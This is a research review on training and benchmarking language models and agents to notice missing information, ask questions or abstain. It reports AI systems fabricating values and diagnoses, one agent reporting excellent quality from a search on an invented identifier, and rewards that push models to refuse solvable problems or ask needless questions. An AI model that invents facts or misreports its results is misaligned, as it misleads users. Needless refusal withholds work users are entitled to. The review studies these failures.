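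Tong and colleagues also trained models only on complete problems. Scores on their Missing-Premise Benchmark, which uses a five-level scale and gives a silent assumption 0, fell from 22.81 to 8.66 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.20 to 5.29 for Qwen3-14B. However, the researchers had already tuned both models on their own synthesised data, so the answer-only training may have removed habits they had only just taught.

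Llama 3.1 8B had no such preparation, and its score rose from 3.28 to 6.18, and from 12.38 to 24.73 on UMWP. Shi and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the same algorithm on problems from the same collection, and afterwards it declined none of the UMWP problems. Both results can be right, because Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know", while a formula or a stated assumption also earns credit on the five-level scale. Answer-only training therefore doesn't lower every measure of how a model handles missing information.

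Answer-only training also seems to affect whether a model points out missing information unprompted more than whether it can recognise the gap. In Tong and colleagues' tests, this training cut Qwen3-8B's score on UMWP from 33.53 to 8.84. But when the prompt permitted "I don't know", the model gave that reply to 72.6% of the problems before training and 74.1% after. Results on another set, SUM, were similar. Both sets contain only unanswerable problems, though, so some of these replies may reflect a general readiness to give up.

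Shi and colleagues' models were also told they could say "I don't know", but they still stopped declining, possibly because their training prompts included the same sentence. The models would have seen it thousands of times without "I don't know" ever earning a point, and could have learned to ignore it. Tong and colleagues' answer-only model may have seen the sentence only in the test.

Comparing released models gives weaker evidence about the same cause. In their study of shorter reasoning, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested six pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary version and a reasoning version. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, and the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning training, but the versions in a pair can differ in their training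 data as well as in what was rewarded.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a model declines too rarely because training never rewards declining, rewarding it should help. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the UMWP problems instead of 8%, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 79% instead of none. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed at least 30% to learn to decline.

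This training can also make a model decline problems it could have solved. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem lacks something at *g*, and would solve it with probability *a* if it were complete. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, declining earns *g* points on average and answering earns (1 − *g*)*a*, so declining pays better when

*g* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

The model should decline an easy problem with *a* = 0.9 once the chance of a gap passes 47%, but a hard one with *a* = 0.25 once it passes 20%. The reward therefore encourages a model to decline problems partly because they are hard.

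The formula also suggests why the proportion of incomplete problems matters. A model that couldn't tell complete problems from incomplete ones would have to set *g* to that proportion. With 10% incomplete, it should decline only problems it would solve less than one time in nine. With 30%, the cut-off rises to 43%, and with 50% it should decline everything. Real models can tell many incomplete problems from complete ones, so the effect is weaker, but accuracy still falls as the proportion rises. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results from Tong and colleagues, who used their own graded reward and 10,000 training problems. The last two columns give the percentage of complete problems solved from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

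| Training problems with a missing premise | Score on the Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

Raising the share of unanswerable problems from 30% to 50% lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points on each collection, so the researchers used 30% in their main experiment. Shi and colleagues found a similar drop. As the share rose from zero to 50%, Llama's average accuracy on complete problems fell from 0.36 to 0.25 and Qwen2.5-7B's from about 0.55 to 0.45, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. Neither study shows how much of the drop came from needless refusals and how much from wrong answers.

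Errors in the training data may add to the problem. Two of the researchers checked altered problems by hand and judged 87% of the alterations correct. If some of the incorrectly altered problems still had an answer, the training rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

The reward in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* discourages needless refusals by subtracting a point when a model abstains from a complete problem. The average reward for declining is then *g* − (1 − *g*), which is higher than the average reward for answering only when *g* exceeds (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a*). For the hard problem with *a* = 0.25, the penalty raises the threshold from 20% to 56%.

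Shi and colleagues also argue that their models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because refusals spread from mathematics to factual questions. After training with 10% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. But all five sets of answerable questions in the study covered mathematics or physics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a solvable exam problem would have scored just as well. To support their claim, they would also need to show that the model still answers ordinary factual questions.

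### A graded reward for five responses

Training a model to say "I don't know" doesn't teach it to write 50 − 12P or ask Maya for the price. Tong and colleagues wanted to encourage those replies too, so they had a language model sort each training reply to an incomplete problem into one of the five categories. The rewards followed the fixed order of the categories, from 1 point for asking to −1 for a silent assumption. About 30% of the problems in the main training set had a missing premise.

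They compared this method with answer-only training and with a version that rewarded only "I don't know" on incomplete problems. The "I don't know" version and the graded version used the same synthetic problems, so they differ almost only in the reward. The table shows scores on the Missing-Premise Benchmark (MPB) and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, MPB | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MPB | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MPB | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
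|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.81 | 83.69 | 29.20 | 88.02 | 3.28 | 80.36 |
| Answers only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 5.29 | 94.84 | 6.18 | 84.15 |
| "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 49.43 | 89.72 | 51.29 | 83.28 |
| Graded reward | 51.73 | 91.50 | 57.20 | 90.60 | 53.56 | 81.43 |

A model that abstained from every problem would score 50. The "I don't know" versions score close to that, and Qwen3-8B trained with the graded reward averages only 51.73. That average could come from abstaining almost every time, or from asking a question on about half of the problems and silently inventing a value for the rest. The training record suggests something in between, because abstention appeared early, and deferred answers and questions then slowly replaced some of the abstentions.

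The graded reward also reduced accuracy on GSM8K less than training to say "I don't know" did for both Qwen models, but more for Llama. On LiveBench, a broader set of tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0 after either answer-only or graded training, so graded training didn't make it refuse many ordinary tasks.

The choice of training problems mattered more than the choice between the two rewards. When the researchers kept the graded reward but took the incomplete problems from other sources, Qwen3-8B scored 47.35 after training on problems from SUM and 15.41 after training on problems made by Treecut, a method that removes one link from the chain of facts leading to the answer.

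#### One scale for training and scoring

The reward and the benchmark rank the same five categories in the same order, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A model trained to produce highly ranked replies should therefore score well whether or not users agree with the ranking. When the prompt permits "I don't know" and the score depends only on whether the model says it, the version trained to say "I don't know" overtakes the graded version, with 95.2% on UMWP compared with 91.3%.

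This objection has little force against the large difference between answer-only training and the other two methods. Most problems in the benchmark have no sensible default, so nearly any scale would score an abstention above an invented number. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the graded reward is better than training a model to say "I don't know". For Qwen3-8B, the advantage is three points on 274 problems, which could be chance. But the graded version scored higher in all nine comparisons (three models on three sets of problems), so it probably does produce more of the replies that the scale rates highly. The score doesn't measure whether those replies help users.

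The benchmark also stops as soon as the model asks a question. An unanswered question earns full marks, and the model gets no training in how to use a reply.

### Training on questions that get an answer

In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask for missing information and continue after getting a reply. They deleted one piece of information from each of a set of GSM8K problems and told the model to answer if it could and otherwise to ask. A second language model, which had the complete problem, played the user and replied. During training, the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer. It also earned half a point for asking about an incomplete problem and lost half a point for asking about a complete one.

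The table shows percentages of problems, with Qwen's reasoning mode on. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama were trained first to imitate example conversations and then with the reward, while Qwen3-8B did best when trained with the reward alone.

| Model | Asked, incomplete problem | Solved, incomplete problem | Asked, complete problem | Solved, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 87.79 |
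| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 97.00 | 73.98 | 5.91 | 85.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 57.75 | 44.92 | 0.08 | 94.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 99.12 | 85.53 | 5.00 | 92.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 64.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 96.42 | 74.49 | 12.59 | 75.74 |

Before training, the two smaller models almost never asked for missing information, although they were prompted to. Afterwards they asked nearly every time and usually solved the problem. They also began to ask needless questions, most of all Llama, which did so on one in eight complete problems. Wang and colleagues judged complete problems on the first reply, so a needless question counted as a failure. These failures more than account for Qwen3-8B's lower accuracy on complete problems, since it solved 97% of those it tried to answer, compared with 95% before training.

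The difference between the first two columns shows how much a score for asking can overstate the benefit to the user. When the researchers added a misleading detail to each incomplete problem, the trained Qwen3-8B still asked a question on 94.8% of them but solved only 49.4%. Where it asked but didn't solve the problem, it may have asked for the wrong thing or misused the reply, and a benchmark that only checks whether the model asks would not detect either failure.

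The skill carried over to harder problems and longer conversations. On Fan and colleagues' competition problems with a premise removed, the share that Qwen3-8B solved rose from 17.3% to 59.6%. On the school problems, allowing up to four turns instead of two raised the model's accuracy from 85.5% to 88.7%, although its training conversations had never included more than one question. The main test leaves out gaps that were too easy or too hard for the model that filtered the problems, so its percentages don't measure how often these models would handle missing information in general.

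#### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

A model may notice that something is missing without knowing what to ask for, and the two skills may need different rewards. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this with ambiguous requests in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In one, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future taxes), but the table lists a figure for each of two years.

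One reward depends on whether the model should have asked. It adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request earns nothing extra. The other reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the information gain is

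log *P*(answer with the reply) − log *P*(answer without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers multiply this by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.42 points. A question such as "Can you tell me more?" would earn close to nothing if the reply didn't reveal the year.

As expected, removing the first reward made the model ask about far fewer ambiguous requests, while removing the second left it still asking but made its answers afterward worse. This is good evidence that whether the model asks and how good its questions are depend on different incentives.

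With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. About 16% of the requests in this benchmark are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would therefore ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. Answering a clear request earned no bonus, so only the small penalty and any loss of accuracy discouraged the model from asking too often.

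#### Questions about software problems

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask about bug reports, taking into account that a user who reports a software fault may not know the answer to a technical question. GPT-5 had removed some kinds of information from the reports, such as error messages or the steps that trigger the fault. CLARITI wrote questions, a simulated user with the full report answered them, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the fault.

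Running the coding agent for every practice question would have been too expensive, so the reward instead checked each set of questions against four criteria, in order: the report didn't already contain the answers, the questions were specific to that report, the user could answer them, and they asked for the kinds of information that had mattered most in earlier tests. A set earned no further credit once it failed a criterion. Without this order, a model could earn credit for answerable questions by asking for facts already in the report.

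The table shows results for 250 reports. "Answerable" is the share of questions that asked for information missing from the shortened report but present in the full one.

| Source of the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
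| CLARITI without the importance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI with all four rewards | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| None, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, apparently because its questions were more useful. About 26% of them were about the error, the kind of information most closely linked to a successful fix, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

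Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the version trained without the answerability reward that questions users can't answer harm the coding agent. The answerability figures don't support this well. The proportion of answerable questions differs by only about three percentage points between that version and the full one, while the share of faults fixed differs by twelve. The version trained only by imitation asked a slightly higher proportion of answerable questions than the full version but still fixed few faults. Removing the answerability reward may have changed the questions in ways the measure doesn't capture.

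Even the fully trained model mostly asked questions that couldn't be answered from the full report. A real user might know more or less than the report contains, and would also have to read the unanswerable questions.

### Changing the reasoning trace

Fan and colleagues suggested that long reasoning and the failure to abstain have a common source in training. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to correct both with a reward that penalises reasoning after a model has noticed a gap. If the trace has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

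0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Suppose a model notices in sentence 10 that Maya's problem has no price. It earns a reward of about 0.92 if it abstains and stops at sentence 12, 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40 and abstains, and 0.13 if it continues to sentence 40 and answers "$14". A model could also raise its reward by not mentioning the missing information until the end. The researchers checked for this and found that the models mostly wrote less instead, and noticed the missing information about as early as before, or earlier.

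They compared this reward with one for correct replies alone and another that added a general length penalty. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and a correct abstention counted as a correct reply. The table gives averages across four models.

| Reward | Trace length in tokens, unanswerable questions | Trace length in tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
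|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correct replies only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| Correct replies and general brevity | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |
| Correct replies and stopping after noticing a gap | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |

All three rewards improved abstention. The average gain for the new reward is 14.7% in the paper's summary but 0.175 in its results section. Rewarding only correct replies shortened the traces on unanswerable questions by just 7%, yet the models still learned to abstain more often. Long traces therefore can't be the main obstacle to abstention. They do waste computation, and the new reward reduces that waste with less loss of accuracy than general brevity does.

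The researchers also gave a small set of questions to people. Unlike the reasoning models, which spent extra effort on unanswerable questions, people took about as long on those as on the others.

A model can also learn to decide whether a problem is complete before trying to solve it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* first tried an ordinary reward on incomplete problems, which raised the abstention rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the trained model recognised in its reasoning traces that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some problems it knew were incomplete.

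The study's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to begin its reasoning trace with a verdict on whether the problem is answerable. If the verdict is no, the model must stop and abstain, and it earns a point when its final reply matches the verdict. After this training, the models abstained in nearly every case where they had detected a gap. This result is partly built into the method, which rewards replies that match the verdict. An early verdict is also risky because some gaps become visible only after several steps of mathematics, and a model that has already declared the problem answerable may be less likely to reconsider.

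#### Learning from examples with and without traces

CRITIC-math, which tests whether models ask about incomplete problems, also has a training set. Huang and colleagues used it for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, without a reward. They collected 10,800 replies from DeepSeek-R1, keeping correct solutions to complete problems and clarification questions about incomplete ones. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B's base model on the replies alone and another on the replies plus R1's reasoning traces. The table compares both copies with the official reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives results for the test's two source collections, MATH 500 and the harder Omni-MATH.

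| Model | Asked, missing premise | Asked, complete problem | Solved, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies alone | 78.4% / 77.9% | 4.1% / 13.2% | 73.4% / 41.1% |
| Trained on replies and traces | 57.4% / 56.7% | 1.2% / 7.5% | 80.8% / 54.9% |
| Official Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 51.6% / 45.8% | 0.0% / 5.3% | 97.5% / 83.7% |

Learning from traces made the model better at solving complete problems and worse at asking about incomplete ones, which Huang and colleagues describe as a dilemma. Both copies solved far fewer problems than the official version. All three started from the same base model, but the official version then had much more training, while the copies were trained only on these examples. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much learning to ask reduces the ability to solve problems.

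Imitation had a different result for Li and colleagues, who trained a model on ambiguous requests. The model never asked a question after the imitation stage and began to ask only after they added rewards. The mix of examples may explain the difference, since nearly half of CRITIC-math's training problems are incomplete, whereas most requests in Li and colleagues' main benchmark are clear.

Training can also reduce the conflict between reasoning and asking. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 55.6% of Wang and colleagues' incomplete problems with its reasoning mode off and 44.9% with it on. After imitation, reasoning still lowered the share solved, from 65.4% to 57.4%, but after training with the reward, it raised the share from 81.7% to 85.5%. The examples in the imitation stage came from Qwen3-8B itself. In training with the reward, the model tried different ways of reasoning, and the training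 reinforced those that led to a useful question and a correct answer.

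## Agents, tools and everyday use

If a chatbot assumes a price for Maya's notebooks, she gets a wrong number that she can still check, but an agent told to order notebooks without being told how many could spend her money on a quantity it assumed without telling her. Agents also work for longer before anyone looks at the result, so a value they assume at the start can affect everything they do afterwards.

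### Long tasks with details removed

Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in three collections. SWE-Bench Pro consists of faults to repair in real software, MCP-Atlas of tasks that need several software tools, and TheAgentCompany of office work at a simulated company. A language model listed the details in each task and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly the task would go without it) and for guessability (how easily an agent could work it out). A detail's priority for removal was

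criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file scores 1 because an agent can't know it without being told. The name of an input file scores 0.5 because the agent might find the file by listing the folder.

One office task asks for the header cells of a spreadsheet to be sky blue (#87CEEB). With the detail deleted, the task only says to change the cells' background colour, while a vaguer version asks for "a specific shade of blue". In a trial on TheAgentCompany, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of tasks with deleted details and 19.2% of tasks with vague ones. This supports the researchers' suggestion that vague wording is easier to miss. The main test used only deletions.

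It has 285 altered tasks. Each agent tried them with and without a tool for asking the user, and a simulated user answered only questions about the missing details. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed at least once in three attempts.

| Collection and model | Complete task | Details removed | Details removed, could ask | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47.0 | 78.0 | 0.15 |
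| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42.0 | 74.0 | 0.07 |
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 0.24 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 0.04 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 91.0 | 0.08 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking questions, while Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing. Sonnet did better than GPT-5.2 without help, presumably because it worked out more of the missing details from the code. But it asked a question in only 11% of its attempts, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2, so its result is weak evidence of what it could have gained by asking more.

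GPT-5.2's gain may be somewhat inflated. Pu and colleagues sorted the tasks by agents' results in trial runs, and called a task "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed. Without asking, GPT-5.2 failed all 31 outcome-critical tasks on SWE-Bench Pro and completed all 69 others. A split that clean suggests that the tasks were sorted using GPT-5.2's own runs. If so, some of its later successes may have come from getting three more attempts.

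#### Gain per question

Gain per question is the rise in success rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions the agent asked across all its attempts. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 about 480, so Sonnet's gain per question was more than twice as large.

Models that ask often gain less from each question, partly because they ask about things that don't matter. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 280 of its 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, although agents could reliably infer the missing detail in a fifth of the tasks. A language model reviewed the questions and judged at least one unnecessary in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any, compared with 8% to 22% for the other four models.

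Pu and colleagues also changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked questions by varying how the prompt described the user. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points, and with a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 additional questions therefore added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 added only about 0.03 each. Sonnet seems to have asked its most useful questions first. For the same reason, an agent that rarely asks can have a high average gain per question even if it would gain more in total by asking more.

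Small gains may also be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average progress was seven points higher when the tool was available. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest gain per question in the table, 0.24, but this comes from a rise of 4.8 points on 85 tasks, or about four tasks.

#### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may not be able to tell that information is missing or unclear until it has started a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in software repair and database queries, each with three to five "blockers". About 42% of the blockers are missing values, and the rest are ambiguous or contradictory instructions. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing says how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 11% of the blockers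 when it could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, and about 61% of them when it had full access.

The benchmark scores questions on recall, the share of blockers that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were about a blocker. Their harmonic mean, Ask-F1, is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

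The table shows percentages for four models. As before, an agent completed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Recall, database tasks | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
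| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

Much of the collapse follows from having several gaps in one task, because an agent can notice most of them and still fail. If an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it asks about all four in about 14% of attempts. It does so in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3%.

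### Missing arguments in tool calls

Agents act through tools, which are functions that software makes available to the model. To call one, the model writes the function's name and a value for each argument. A function that buys shares might need a company, a price and a quantity. If the user asks for 100 shares without naming the company, the model can ask, look for the answer with another tool, write a placeholder such as "unknown", or invent a company.

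An invented argument in a tool call can be hard to spot because the user may see only the result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3-32B that analysed factory data. When asked for defect trends at a station where parts are glued together, the model made up a plausible identifier for the station, and a search for it found no records. The agent interpreted the empty result as an absence of defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers.

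Other software can at least detect a placeholder. The checking rules in *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, treat an empty value, "N/A" or "unknown" as a missing argument. They also reject typical defaults and any value that doesn't appear word for word in the information available to the model. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, also fails calls with placeholder values but accepts a missing value that the model infers correctly from context. That seems closer to what users want. Most people who have just mentioned their home city would rather a weather tool use it than ask for it.

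#### The Berkeley benchmark

The best-known test of missing arguments is part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It includes 200 conversations in which the user leaves out a needed value at one turn and 200 in which a needed function is temporarily unavailable. The benchmark defines a good response as asking or explaining the problem without calling a tool. The user's next message supplies whatever was missing.

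*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the benchmark's scoring program skips the turn with the missing information, so a question and a guess get the same credit there. The benchmark once checked that turn, but its developers removed the check eight days later. As *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) also points out, the user's messages follow a fixed script, so nobody answers the model's questions. Asking can even lower a model's score, because a model that asks a question when the script expects a function call fails the whole conversation.

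Liu and Han therefore made their own measure from the benchmark's data. Each altered conversation has a complete version, so they compared what a model did at the same turn with and without the missing piece. They counted attempts to change something, such as placing an order, but not lookups. The table gives percentages for 223 pairs. The altered conversation lacks a value in 107 of them and a function in 116.

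| Model | Official score, incomplete versions | Acted when complete | Held back when incomplete | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

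A model that always acts, or never does, would average 50. The first five averages are within the margin of error of each other, so the table doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 is the best judge of when to act, but it does show that the models make different errors. GPT-5.4 held back most often when something was missing, but held back on about one in six complete requests too. Qwen3.6-27B had the best official score of these models and acted on more than four in ten incomplete requests.

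A short instruction raised the official score without improving the model's decisions. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions, it acted on 97.8% of complete requests but held back on only 65.9% of incomplete ones. The average of the two rates hardly changed, while the official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points depending on the category. Most of the newly passed conversations they examined had previously failed because the model stopped working at a later turn, so tuning a model to this score would train it to keep going.

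Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same flaw independently in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*. GPT-5 asked at some point in 97.5% of the conversations with a missing value and had an official score of 41%. xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specially for tool calls, asked in 8.5% of them and scored 74.5%. In one example, an agent filled a missing argument with "my_token" and still passed, because it recovered when the user supplied the real value at the next turn.

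GPT-5.4 asked in only 44% of these conversations, although Liu and Han found that it attempted to change something at just 11.4% of the turns with a missing value. These results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues have separate categories for replies that call any tool, even just to look something up, and for replies that decline. A model can therefore avoid making a change without being counted as asking.

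### When an expected input never arrives

Sometimes the user supplies an input but the software fails to pass it on. Vohra (2026) simulated this in *Hearsay* by asking Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole and give a diagnosis, without attaching an image. The prompt stated "number of image attachments: 1", as it might if a program had lost the file. Most versions of the prompt also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra ran each version 100 times and collected 11,700 replies.

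*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), an article from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the models declined about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Vohra's breakdown implies that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in nearly half of its replies, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in under 1%, so GPT-5.4 produced about nine in ten of the invented diagnoses.

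The description of the patient influenced what the models invented. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies about chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients. Claude refused every question about a mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but diagnosed melanoma in 94% of replies when the patient was a 65-year-old white man. Both diseases are more common in those groups, so the models may have been using real differences in risk. That would still be a poor basis for a diagnosis. Sapio notes that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes melanoma.

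Small changes in wording could also matter. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times for the same patient, but GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for another patient hardly changed. A hospital that tested Claude only with "skin lesion" would have concluded that it was safe.

The models had to reply in a fixed format with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning, but they could leave the diagnosis empty. In 62 of its 94 invented melanoma diagnoses, Claude acknowledged in the text that there was no image but still named the disease in the diagnosis field. A doctor reading the whole reply would see that the diagnosis rested on an assumption, but a program that copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record would leave that out.

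An unfilled template field is a similar failure. One template that Mao and colleagues reproduce is a request for song recommendations "that are perfect for {user_requirement}". If the program doesn't replace the part in braces, the model could point out the error, ask what the user likes, or recommend some popular songs. In the last case, the user would probably think the recommendations were bad. No study described here tests which response is most common. Vohra's results suggest that it would vary a lot between models, though a name in braces is a much more visible sign of a mistake than a missing image. Developers don't need to depend on the model, since a program can search a prompt for unfilled fields before sending it.

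### Requirements that the prompt doesn't state

A prompt can contain every value and still leave out a developer's preference. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose instructions don't mention visas. The model may or may not remind travellers about visa rules, but it still has to fill the gap with a default.

The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and left out others, then checked how often the replies met each one. In 41.1% of cases, a model reliably met an unstated requirement, meaning that it did so in more than 98% of its replies to a particular prompt. Models did best on formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather,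 at 22.9%.

These defaults were less stable than explicit instructions. When a newer version replaced a model, satisfaction fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The underlying problem is likely to remain, because developers don't control the defaults they rely on, and these can change with the next model.

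Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by up to 19%. The researchers got better results by testing which requirements a model already met and stating mainly the others, but a developer has to repeat those tests after every update.

### What happens in everyday use

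Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also needs the user's permission by default to edit files or run commands, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry. The product enforces this permission rule, but the model has to notice that a value is missing before it can ask about it.

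Anthropic examined how people used Claude Code between October 2025 and early 2026. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop, based on samples of 500,000.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
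|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
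| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a quarter of Claude's stops were for an incomplete request or missing access. The largest group was about choosing between approaches, where the user may have given all the relevant facts but not a preference. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked in some of these cases, though a user can also remember a detail that nobody could have known was missing.

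These data can't show how often Claude guessed when it should have asked, because they don't record silent assumptions that nobody noticed. Claude also did the classifying. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Asking the user a question is more disruptive when an agent does it than in a chat. Pu and colleagues point out that it interrupts the person's other work, leaves the task waiting for a reply, and can reduce trust if it happens too often. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Anthropic's data lasted over 45 minutes. If a user leaves an agent alone for that long and it stops in the second minute to ask a question, the user loses most of the benefit of using it.

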